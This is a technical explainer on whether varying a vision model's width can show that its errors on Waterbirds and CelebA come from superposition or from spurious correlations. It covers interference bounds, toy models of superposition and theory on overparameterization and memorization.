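# Can changing a vision model's width show whether its errors come from superposition or from spurious correlations?

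## Two explanations for the same error, and what each predicts about model size

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The last layer gives a score for every label. Training adjusts the network's weights (the multipliers inside its layers) until the network correctly labels a large set of examples. This process, rather than a programmer, determines which properties of the pictures the network uses.

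Suppose a classifier that labels birds as "waterbird" or "landbird" sees a picture of a gull in a forest and returns "landbird". The error would come from superposition if the network registered the gull's webbed feet but stored so many properties in so few numbers that the forest distorted its record of the feet. It would come from a spurious correlation if that record was fine but the forest influenced the label more, because nearly every waterbird in the training pictures was on water. Superposition suggests using a larger network to fix the error, while a spurious correlation suggests changing the training data or the training objective. Making the network wider and checking whether the error goes away might therefore seem to be a way to tell which explanation is right.

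### Birds, backgrounds and groups

The gull comes from Waterbirds, a standard test set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

CelebA, the other common dataset in this literature, is a collection of celebrity face photographs from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair. The training set has 162,770 photographs, few of which show blond men.

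Here, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "webbed feet" or "forest background". Webbed feet are a *core feature* because they are relevant to the true label whatever the background. The background is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label in the training data but isn't tied to it in general. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes the connection between a spurious feature and the label as statistical but not causal.

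Crossing the label with the spurious feature gives four groups. *SAGE* (2026) lists their sizes in both training sets:

| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond man | 1,387 |

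The *majority fraction* is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. It is 0.95 for Waterbirds. A *conflict image* is one in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, like the gull in the forest. In CelebA, gender strongly predicts whether someone is blond only for men, 98% of whom are not, so the conflict images that matter there are the blond men.

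Average error can hide high error in small groups, so researchers also compute the error in each group separately and report the highest, the *worst-group error*. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, by *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimizes the average loss over all examples. On Waterbirds, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group; on CelebA, it was 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set, so if the worst group is the one with 56 images, a 40% error rate there lowers the average accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

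One response is *reweighting*, which makes examples from small groups count more in the loss. The usual version divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so all four groups carry equal weight. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land.

A network's training error falls as the network grows, and the *interpolation threshold* is the size at which that error first reaches zero. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls a network well past this threshold *overparameterized*. A network with zero training error can still misclassify new conflict images. The ResNet-50 above classified every training image in the worst Waterbirds group correctly but misclassified 40% of that group's test images.

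### Crowding: the feet are there, but the readout is wrong

A layer with $m$ units produces $m$ numbers for each image, and one can treat them as the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional space. The number $m$ is the layer's *width*; in convolutional networks, people count channels instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network writes each feature along a *feature direction* in this space. If feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the layer's activation is

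$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Later layers recover a feature by measuring how far $h$ extends along some readout direction $v_i$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, split the result of a linear readout into parts. Leaving out a term for noise, it is

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

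The term with $f_i$ is the signal. The sum is *interference*, a false contribution from other active features whose directions overlap with the readout.

If all the directions were at right angles, and each readout followed its own feature's direction, the sum would be zero. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles. If a layer represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues showed it in very small networks trained on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features are active most of the time represents only the two most important ones. When the features are rarely active, the network represents more than two, with overlapping directions that cause some interference. The *superposition hypothesis* proposes that large trained networks do the same thing.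 The toy models show that superposition can happen under natural-looking conditions, but Elhage and colleagues said it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

The smallest possible case that Shi and colleagues work through, two features in a single dimension, can illustrate how this turns a gull into a landbird. Suppose one feature is "webbed feet" and the other is "forest background" (the bird labels are an illustration, not theirs). Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the two are stored in opposite directions, so $h = f_{\text{feet}} - f_{\text{forest}}$. The feet are read by applying ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to $h$, and the forest by applying it to $-h$.

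- A waterbird on water gives $h = 1$. The readout is right: feet, no forest.
- A landbird in a forest gives $h = -1$. The readout is right again: forest, no feet.
- A waterbird in a forest gives $h = 0$, and both features read as absent.

A classifier that answers "waterbird" only when it detects webbed feet will misclassify the gull, even though it gives the forest no weight. Less extreme overlap only weakens the webbed-feet signal. If the directions for webbed feet and forest have length 1 and a dot product of −0.6, the signal is 0.4 instead of 1, which may or may not be enough for the classifier to answer "waterbird".

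This arrangement is also a sensible outcome of training. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, both are active together with probability $p^2$, and the shared code has an expected error of $2p^2$. Storing one feature exactly and treating the other as always absent has an expected error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. The survey's formal definition of superposition requires overlapping directions and a decoder that recovers each feature well on average, and the shared code meets both requirements for small $p$. But it fails on every image where both features are active, which in Waterbirds is 56 of 4,795 images.

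Elhage and colleagues also found that features which seldom occur together tend to get directions that interfere, negatively where possible. Features that often occur together get directions at right angles if there is room, and directions close to each other if there isn't. Their data were artificial, but if the same holds for Waterbirds, the direction for "webbed feet" would point partly against the one for "forest" and lie close to the one for "water". Interference would then fall on exactly the conflict images, where a forest background would suppress the model's detection of webbed feet and a water background would make it faintly detect webbed feet on a bird that has none.

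*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that connect images with text, proposes this sort of mechanism. It hypothesizes that if one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", the model may confuse a red circle with a green square. But a neuron's response to two features doesn't by itself show that they interfere, because interference depends on the angle between the feature directions. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both, yet the features don't interfere because their directions don't overlap.

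In a trained network, nobody knows those directions in advance, so researchers commonly estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item has a direction, which researchers treat as a candidate feature.

### Shortcuts: the readout is right, but the forest counts for too much

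Now suppose the layer has plenty of room and later layers read both features perfectly. The gull can still come out as a landbird. Take a classifier whose score for "waterbird" is

$$(\text{webbed feet}) + 2\,(\text{water}) - 2\,(\text{forest}),$$

with a positive score meaning "waterbird". These weights are made up, but they show the mechanism. A waterbird on water scores 3 and a landbird in a forest scores −2, both correct. The gull in the forest scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is "landbird". A landbird on water scores 2, and the answer is "waterbird". Nothing has corrupted any reading.

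Training can produce weights like these because they fit most of the training data. A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of rule a *shortcut*, meaning one that does well on test data drawn the same way as the training data but fails when conditions change. Its best-known example is a network that fails to recognize a cow on a beach because the cows it trained on stood on grass.

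Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a nested set of decision rules. Some rules fit the training images, some of those also work on new images from the same source, and only some of these, including the intended rule, keep working when the source changes. A shortcut meets the first two conditions but not the third. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned location instead of shape. It did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. No test with the original layout could have exposed this, since shape and location gave the same answers there. Conflict images test Waterbirds models in the same way, by pairing birds with backgrounds that suggest the wrong answer.

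There is some direct evidence that the background matters in classifiers trained on Waterbirds. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute to a label's score. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the maps for an ERM-trained network spread over the whole image, with much of the heat on the background. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes the reverse of the gull example, a landbird on water that the classifier labels "waterbird", and attributes the mistake to the water.

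Heat maps like these fit the shortcut explanation, but they don't rule out crowding. Forest pixels would affect the score whether the classifier gives the forest its own weight or the forest distorts the model's reading of the feet, and a heat map doesn't distinguish the two. The pattern of mistakes doesn't either, because both mechanisms can make the model misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water without affecting the other two groups.

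Not every model makes this mistake. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) left Waterbirds out of its final evaluation because three pretrained vision models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) did not seem to pick up the background correlation at all.

### The width test and what it takes for granted

Changing a model's width might help distinguish the two mechanisms because they seem to respond to it differently. More dimensions leave more room between feature directions, which reduces interference. In one toy-model analysis that Shi and colleagues discuss, the resulting loss falls as $1/m$. The extra room doesn't seem to help a classifier that detects the forest correctly but weights it too heavily. A larger network may even do worse, as Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 for worst-group error under reweighting.

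A simple test is to train the same architecture at several widths, holding everything else as constant as possible (a *width sweep*), and measure the error on waterbirds on land at each width. The test attributes the error to superposition if it shrinks as the network widens, and to the spurious correlation if it stays the same or grows. One can also run the test in the other direction by inserting a narrow layer (a *bottleneck*) and checking whether the error gets worse.

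The reasoning needs three assumptions.

1. **Width changes only crowding.** The wide network has to represent the same features as the narrow one and differ only in how much their directions overlap. The activations also have to spread into the added space. The number of dimensions they actually occupy, the layer's *effective dimension*, can be far below its width.
2. **Interference causes natural errors.** Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a network fail. Nobody tuned the gull picture against the network. For crowding to explain the error, interference has to be strong enough to flip the label on images like that one.
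3. **Reliance on the spurious feature does not itself fall with width.** If a wider network happened to put less weight on the forest, the error would shrink with no change in interference, and the test would credit superposition with a mistake that came from the background cue.

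## How interference should fall as a layer gets wider: theory and toy models

The width test assumes that interference shrinks as a layer gets wider. If the layer keeps representing the same features, a short calculation shows how fast interference falls. But training can also lead a wider layer to represent more features, in which case interference may not shrink.

### Reading one feature from a crowded layer

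Suppose every feature direction has length 1 and a later layer reads feature $i$ along that feature's own direction, $w_i$. The earlier formula for a readout then simplifies to

$$w_i \cdot h = \sum_j f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j) = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The feature's own activation comes through in full because $w_i \cdot w_i = 1$. Inactive features add nothing because $f_j = 0$. Interference therefore depends on how many other features are active and how much their directions overlap with $w_i$.

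In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120° apart, so that every pair has an overlap of −½. A pure red reads as 1 for red and −½ for green and blue, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. But no decoder can tell a dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) from a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3). They land on the same point of the plane, because the salmon's green and blue cut its red readout from 1 to 1/3. If at most two of the three colours are active at a time, each point represents only one colour, but the code can no longer represent salmon or white.

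### How small the overlaps can be

When $v$ directions share $m$ dimensions and $v$ is larger than $m$, there is a limit to how small the overlaps can get. Shi and colleagues give a short proof. Write the dot products of all pairs of directions into a table with $v$ rows and $v$ columns. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to $v$. As a matrix, the table has at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, which also add up to $v$. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when all $m$ eigenvalues equal $v/m$, which makes it $v^2/m$. Subtracting the $v$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $v(v-m)/m$ for the $v(v-1)$ entries off the diagonal. Their average square is then at least $(v-m)/(m(v-1))$, and the largest overlap can't be below the square root of that:

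$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{v-m}{m(v-1)}}.$$

For 10,000 directions, the bound is about 0.100 at $m = 100$, 0.049 at $m = 400$ and 0.023 at $m = 1{,}600$. When $v$ is much larger than $m$, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the width roughly halves it.

Directions meet the bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, ignoring sign. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that at most $m(m+1)/2$ directions can be arranged this way. For $m = 100$ this is 5,050, so some pair among 10,000 directions must overlap by more than the bound. On average, random directions overlap by about as much as the bound, though their worst pairs overlap by more. Their mean squared overlap is $1/m$, because the squares of a unit vector's $m$ coordinates add up to 1.

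### From small overlaps to wrong readings

In an image where "forest" has strength 1, an overlap of −0.1 between "webbed feet" and "forest" would lower the reading for the feet from 1 to 0.9. This drop alone would rarely change anything. With random directions, wrong readings come from many small overlaps that happen to add up.

Suppose 20 other features are active, each with strength 1, and all directions are random. Each contributes an overlap with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, so their sum has variance $20/m$. A later layer counts the feature as present if the readout exceeds ½. If the feature is absent, the reading is wrong when the interference is above ½. If it is present, the reading is wrong when the interference is below −½, which is equally likely. Treating the sum as normally distributed gives

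$$\text{error rate} \approx Q\!\left(\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{20/m}}\right) = Q\!\left(\sqrt{m/80}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$.

| Width $m$ | Mean squared interference | Readout error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| 1,600 | 0.0125 | 0.0004% |

The squared interference falls by a factor of four from each row to the next, exactly in proportion to $1/m$. The error rate falls by a factor of about 10 and then by more than 3,000. A power law fitted to the first two error rates would have an exponent of about 1.7, while one fitted to the last two would have an exponent of about 5.8.

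*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) describes earlier work that used the normal approximation for interference among random codewords. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, compared the approximation with simulations of 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions and found that it came close to the simulated failure rates when failures were rare. He also proved an upper bound on the failure rate that shrinks exponentially with $m/k$, where $k$ is the number of active features. With 20 active features and a tolerance of ½, every 160 additional units divide the exponential factor in this bound by about 2.7.

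Classification accuracy behaves more like the error column than the squared interference. A classifier returns the label with the highest score, so a small distortion affects accuracy only if it changes which label that is. The shape of an accuracy curve also depends on the mix of images. The error rate in the example depends only on the ratio $m/k$, so an image with 80 active features has the same 13% error at $m = 400$ as one with 20 active features at $m = 100$. If half the images have 20 active features and half have 80, the average error falls from 21% to 7% to 0.6% over the three widths, and nearly all the error at the largest width comes from the images with 80. Interference can therefore produce many different accuracy curves, so no single exponent in accuracy data identifies superposition.

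It is also easier to read one feature correctly than all of them. If 20 of 10,000 features are active, the other 9,980 readouts give about 1,300 false positives per image at $m = 100$ and 126 at $m = 400$. At $m = 1{,}600$, there is about one false positive in every 26 images. By Vompa's bound, about 2,300 dimensions are enough to keep all 10,000 readouts within ½ of their true values with 99% probability, if there is no other noise.

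These guarantees cover typical combinations of features, but not every combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who model features as either on or off, show that a layer with well-spread directions can correctly identify the active features in almost all random combinations of up to roughly $m/\log v$ features. Their guarantee for every possible combination is weaker, covering only about $\sqrt{m}$ active features even with the most evenly spread directions. For 10,000 features and $m = 1{,}600$, these limits are about 170 and 40, ignoring constant factors. A layer can therefore identify the active features correctly in nearly all images and still fail on a few particular combinations.

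Random interference should raise the error in all four Waterbirds groups by similar amounts. A waterbird on water has other active features too, and their overlaps are just as likely to add up badly as those of the gull in the forest. If interference explains the high error rate on conflict images, "forest" and "webbed feet" probably overlap much more than two random directions would. The calculation above doesn't show how fast such an overlap shrinks with width, and correlated features may even share directions because doing so lowers the training loss.

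### Weak and strong superposition

The calculations so far took the features and their directions as given, but a trained network learns both. Liu, Liu and Gore studied how the loss then depends on width, using a slightly modified version of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues. Each artificial input has $v$ features. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and an active feature has a random strength between 0 and 2. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers with a weight matrix, then rebuilds all $v$ features using the same matrix, a bias and a ReLU. The loss is the squared difference between the rebuilt and original features.

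Their main addition was to control superposition with weight decay, a standard training term that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Under strong decay, infrequent features lose their directions almost completely. Negative decay instead pulls every feature's weight vector towards length 1, so nearly every feature keeps a direction. Networks with the same width and data could therefore have very different amounts of superposition.

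In *weak superposition*, the network represents only the most frequent features, with little overlap, and ignores the rest. The loss then comes almost entirely from the ignored features. Each one adds its frequency times its mean squared strength, which is 4/3 here. If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto 1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, and the network represents the top $m$ features, then the total frequency of the ignored features, and therefore the loss, falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss.

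In *strong superposition*, the network represents all the features and their directions overlap. The loss comes from interference and, because it is a squared error, depends on the squared overlaps, which scale as $1/m$. In experiments with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues found a loss close to $1/m$ for three quite different frequency patterns. It fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest. Their results fit a rule, which they did not derive, that the exponent is the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, so it rises above 1 when $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. Their explanation is that only about $m^2/2$ directions can stay nearly at right angles, so some of the rarer features end up with larger overlaps.

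At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss. In this setting at least, superposition makes better use of limited width, because a network that avoids interference has to ignore some features entirely, which raises the loss more than interference does. Similarly, a narrow image classifier without superposition might show no interference with a webbed-feet feature simply because it doesn't represent that feature.

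Liu and colleagues also fitted the loss of four families of language models against width and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. However, their evidence for superposition in those models concerns the output head, the layer that scores every possible next token, and they did not test vision models. Shi and colleagues consider the match a reason for further tests, since measuring the head does not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

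### A critical width

In those experiments, weight decay moved the networks between the two regimes. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found that width can also change how many features a network represents. They trained the same kind of toy model on 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time.

At small widths, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, the network represented more features, until at a critical width $m^*$ it represented all 10,000. The loss fell slowly with width below $m^*$ and approximately as $1/m$ above it.

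Superposition occurred on both sides of this transition, since the number of represented features always exceeded the number of dimensions. The ratio between the two peaked near $m^*$. This partial representation therefore differs from the ideal case of weak superposition, where the represented features don't overlap.

The transition comes from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs an amount that depends on how often and how strongly it is active, whatever the width. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and falls with width. With $v$ features in total and $k$ active on average, the loss per feature in their model is approximately

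$$\frac{4k}{3v} \ \text{ far below } m^*, \qquad \frac{2k^2}{3mv}\log\frac{v}{k} \ \text{ far above } m^*.$$

Only the expression on the right contains $m$. The two become comparable at a width of order

$$m^* \sim k \log\frac{v}{k}.$$

The formula, which leaves out a constant factor, gives about 265 for 50 active features out of 10,000 and about 124 for the earlier example with 20. The 13% error rate at $m = 100$ may therefore describe a layer that training would not produce, because a network that narrow would probably leave some features out.

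The reason crowding can persist below $m^*$ is that each newly represented feature also becomes a new source of interference. Suppose, for illustration, that a network represents 25 features per dimension until it has represented all 10,000, and that each feature is active in 0.2% of images. Using the same random directions and threshold as before:

| Width $m$ | Features represented | Active on average | Readout error |
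|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 400 | 10,000 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.0004% |

Between $m = 100$ and $m = 400$, squared overlaps shrink by a factor of four, but the layer has four times as many active features interfering with one another, so a represented feature is exactly as hard to read as before. Once there are no more features to add, additional width reduces interference and the error rate falls sharply.

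The constant ratio of 25 is a simplification, but it has some basis in the earlier toy models. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling a model's dimensions doubles the number of features it learns, provided there are many more features than dimensions. They also found that features move abruptly between being ignored, sharing dimensions and having a dimension of their own. If something similar happens in an image classifier, the error on gulls in forests could stay level over several widths and then drop when the network starts to represent webbed feet.

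Real features vary in frequency. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, networks represented the common ones first. The critical width rose, but the loss fell because common features had more room and less interference. If a dataset has a few very common properties and many rare ones, a layer may need to be considerably wider to represent all the rare ones.

The theory has had little testing outside toy models. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. When the width was below a critical value of the same form, the loss stopped improving at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to discarded features. Guo and colleagues expect similar transitions in other networks but haven't checked other architectures or losses. Their calculation also assumes that each feature corresponds to a single direction,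 and it handles correlated features only when every pair is related in the same way, so it doesn't cover the strong link between water and waterbirds.

### What a width sweep should show

In the simplest case, a layer already represents all the relevant features and its errors come from interference. Widening it should then reduce squared interference roughly as $1/m$. Classification error should also fall, perhaps slowly at first and then steeply. The shape of that curve depends on how many features are active in each image and how close the scores are to the decision boundary.

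Below the critical width, the same network could show a nearly flat curve, because the extra dimensions would go to additional features, some of which may be irrelevant to telling waterbirds from landbirds. If even 512 channels are too few, a sweep from 64 to 512 could show no improvement despite superposition at every width. Researchers can't rule this out by calculating $m^*$, because they don't know how many features an image classifier could represent or how many are active in a typical image. Bottleneck experiments, which narrow the layer instead of widening it, have the same problem.

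A curve can also be flat because interference is too weak to affect the label. At $m = 1{,}600$ in the first example, 10,000 features share 1,600 dimensions, so there is plenty of superposition, but only about four readings in a million are wrong. Doubling the width again would have no visible effect on accuracy. Such a flat curve is evidence against interference as the cause of the remaining errors, even though the features still overlap. The superposition hypothesis is about how a network stores features, and it doesn't require the overlaps to cause mistakes.

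The effect of widening a layer can also depend on whether the number of layers changes. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) compares two language models with the same number of parameters, one with layers twice as wide but only a quarter as many of them. Earlier scaling experiments suggest the two should perform about equally well. If they also learn the same features in total, each layer of the wider model has to hold four times as many features in twice as many dimensions, so it is more crowded than a layer of the narrower one. Katta treats this as a puzzle for the superposition hypothesis, because how rare a feature is in the data doesn't depend on the network's shape. This is a reason to keep the number of layers constant in a width sweep instead of removing layers to save parameters.

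A falling curve does not prove superposition either. In the ideal case where features do not overlap, the toy model's loss still falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, because wider networks leave out fewer features. For $\alpha = 2$ that is $1/m$, the same rate that strong superposition produces when $\alpha$ is below about 1.5. Liu and colleagues also mention theories in which the loss of very large networks falls as $1/m$ because many units do the same job and their random errors average out. Attributing a falling curve to reduced interference would require evidence that the wide and narrow networks represent the same features and that these features overlap less in the wide network.

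These toy models also leave out spurious correlations, the competing explanation. Liu and colleagues' networks received new random inputs at every training step, so they could not memorize a small training set. They were trained to reconstruct every feature, and had no label they could predict from a background. A classifier trained on Waterbirds can both memorize training examples and rely on backgrounds, and extra width can affect how it does either, even if interference falls exactly as the theory predicts.

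## Why a larger network can rely more on a spurious feature: theory and simulation

A network past the interpolation threshold can classify every training image correctly in more than one way. On Waterbirds, it could use the birds' feet and memorize the pictures where the feet are hard to see, or it could use the background and memorize the 240 pictures where the background suggests the wrong label. Both solutions have zero training error, so the error doesn't determine which one the network learns. Sagawa and colleagues argued in 2020 that training favors the solution that requires memorizing fewer examples. When conflict images are rare, that can be the solution that relies on the spurious feature.

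A small network can't memorize much, so if it relies on the background, it will misclassify most conflict images in training. Reweighting makes those mistakes add heavily to the training loss because the two conflict groups carry half the total weight. This pushes a small network towards the core feature. The pressure disappears once a network is large enough to memorize every conflict image.

### What it costs to memorize an example

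Sagawa and colleagues made the argument precise for a linear classifier. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either +1 or −1. The classifier sees a core feature $x_{\text{core}}$, which is $y$ plus noise, and a spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$, which is $a$ plus noise. It also sees $N$ further numbers that are pure noise. The score is

$$w_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}} + w_{\text{noise}} \cdot x_{\text{noise}},$$

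and its sign is the predicted label. Increasing $N$ makes the model larger. The variance of each noise number shrinks as $N$ grows, so the squared length of an example's noise vector stays close to a constant, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.

When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. Adding $\alpha$ times one example's noise vector to $w_{\text{noise}}$ therefore changes that example's score by $\alpha\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and has almost no effect on any other score. Here, memorization means correcting a training example in this way, which does not help the model classify new examples. Changing a score by $c$ requires $\alpha = c/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which adds $c^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector, so the squared length grows roughly in proportion to the number of memorized examples.

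The length matters because of how logistic regression behaves when it can fit all its training data. As the weights grow, the loss keeps falling and their direction approaches that of the *minimum-norm* solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Reweighting doesn't change this solution, because every example must reach that score regardless of its weight in the loss.

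### The two norm bounds

Suppose the classifier ignores the core feature. The proof gives the spurious feature a weight of 1.3125 and assumes so little noise that every spurious reading is within 0.2 of +1 or −1. Examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label then score at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05, so they need no memorization. A conflict example can score as low as −1.2 × 1.3125 = −1.575, and memorizing it adds about 2.61, which is just enough. With $n_{\min}$ conflict examples, the squared length satisfies

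$$\|w\|^2 \leq c_1 + \frac{c_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $c_1$ is about 1.7 and $c_2$ about 6.8.

Now suppose the classifier ignores the spurious feature. If the core feature's noise has variance 1, about 16% of its readings have the wrong sign. Putting more weight on the core feature only makes these examples worse, so the classifier has to memorize them. They occur in every group, so the cost grows with the total number of training examples, $n$:

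$$\|w\|^2 \geq \frac{c_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

If conflict examples are a small enough share of the data, ignoring the core feature gives the shorter weight vector.

A classifier can also use both features, so the full proof covers every possible combination. The minimum-norm solution can't have a larger norm than the purely spurious one constructed above, which limits how much it can memorize. Under the conditions below, it memorizes at most one in 200 majority examples. Since the core feature is too noisy to classify the rest on its own, the solution must put substantial weight on the spurious feature, which causes errors on new conflict examples.

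Theorem 1 in the paper gives sufficient conditions for this to happen:

- The majority fraction is at least 2000/2001, and there are at least 100 conflict examples.
- The core feature's noise has variance at least 1.
- The spurious feature's noise has variance at most $1/(16 \log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples.
- $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.
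- $N$ is sufficiently large.

The worst-group error is then at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. For comparison, the theorem also covers a model with no noise features ($N = 0$), trained with reweighting on very many examples. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 if the majority fraction is exactly 2000/2001, the core noise has variance 1 and the spurious feature has no noise. In the reweighted data, the spurious feature carries no information about the label. A classifier that uses only the core feature is wrong about 16% of the time in every group.

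The theorem requires at least 200,000 majority examples and a spurious feature whose noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06 or less. These conditions are far from those of Waterbirds. The theorem proves that a larger model can rely more on a spurious feature, but it doesn't show how common this is.

### Counting the examples to memorize

Sagawa and colleagues also ran simulations under less extreme conditions. They generated 3,000 training examples, each with 100 core coordinates equal to $y$ plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious coordinates equal to $a$ plus noise of variance 1. The majority fraction was 0.9. They used a *random-features model*, which passed these 200 coordinates through a fixed layer of $m$ random ReLU units, where $m$ is the model's width. They trained only the final layer, using reweighted logistic regression.

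A heuristic calculation, separate from the proof, suggests that a large model should rely on the spurious feature because that leaves fewer examples to memorize. The average of the 100 core coordinates is $y$ plus noise of variance 1. Its sign is wrong with probability 15.9%, so a classifier that used only the core feature would have to memorize about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The average of the spurious coordinates has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so noise almost never flips its sign. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would have to memorize just the conflict examples.

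| Majority fraction | To memorize, using only the spurious feature | To memorize, using only the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 476 |
| 0.8 | 600 | 476 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 476 |
| 0.95 | 150 | 476 |

Fitting the training data with the spurious feature takes a smaller weight norm once the majority fraction exceeds about 0.84. The theorem's threshold is much higher, at 0.9995, perhaps because the constants in the proof are loose.

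The same count can be applied when the noise varies. At a majority fraction of 0.9, if the spurious coordinates are made noisier, a classifier relying on them must also memorize some majority examples. Relying on either feature requires memorizing the same number of examples when the core noise has about 2.1 times the variance of the spurious noise. The count is crude because it lets the classifier use only one feature and gives every memorized example equal weight.

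### What the simulations found

The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. As the number of random units grew, the worst-group error rose and levelled off at around 55%, even though the average error was lower than in the small models. The large models did very well on new majority examples and badly on new conflict examples.

A classifier that used only the spurious feature would misclassify nearly every conflict example, so an error of 55% implies that something else also affected the large models' predictions. They may have given the core feature some weight, or their memorized examples may have added noise to the scores.

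To test whether the spurious feature was responsible, Sagawa and colleagues replaced it with noise centered on zero, so that the spurious coordinates no longer carried any information about $a$. An overparameterized model then had the lowest worst-group error, so the extra units did harm only when there was a spurious signal to use. This control is stronger evidence than the rising curve alone, because a larger model could also do worse for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature.

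The effects of majority fraction and noise broadly agreed with the count. Raising the majority fraction made large models do worse relative to small ones. At a majority fraction of 0.5, the overparameterized models had a lower worst-group error than every underparameterized model. Reducing the noise in the spurious feature also made the large models worse but had little effect on the small ones. Small models had the advantage only when the ratio of core noise to spurious noise was at least 1. The count's estimate was somewhat higher, at 2.1, but a difference is expected because a real classifier can combine the two features.

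Without reweighting, the worst-group error in the simulation was above 48% at every model size. Under ordinary ERM, using the spurious feature lowers even a small model's average loss, so small models rely on it too. This suggests that a width sweep of networks trained by ERM would show worst-group error staying high rather than clearly rising.

Strong regularization, which penalizes large weights and can prevent the model from fitting every training example, also weakened the effect. At a penalty strength of 0.1, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error under reweighting, but at a strength of 10, the larger models seemed to do better over the range of sizes tested. The result of a width sweep could therefore depend on the regularization strength.

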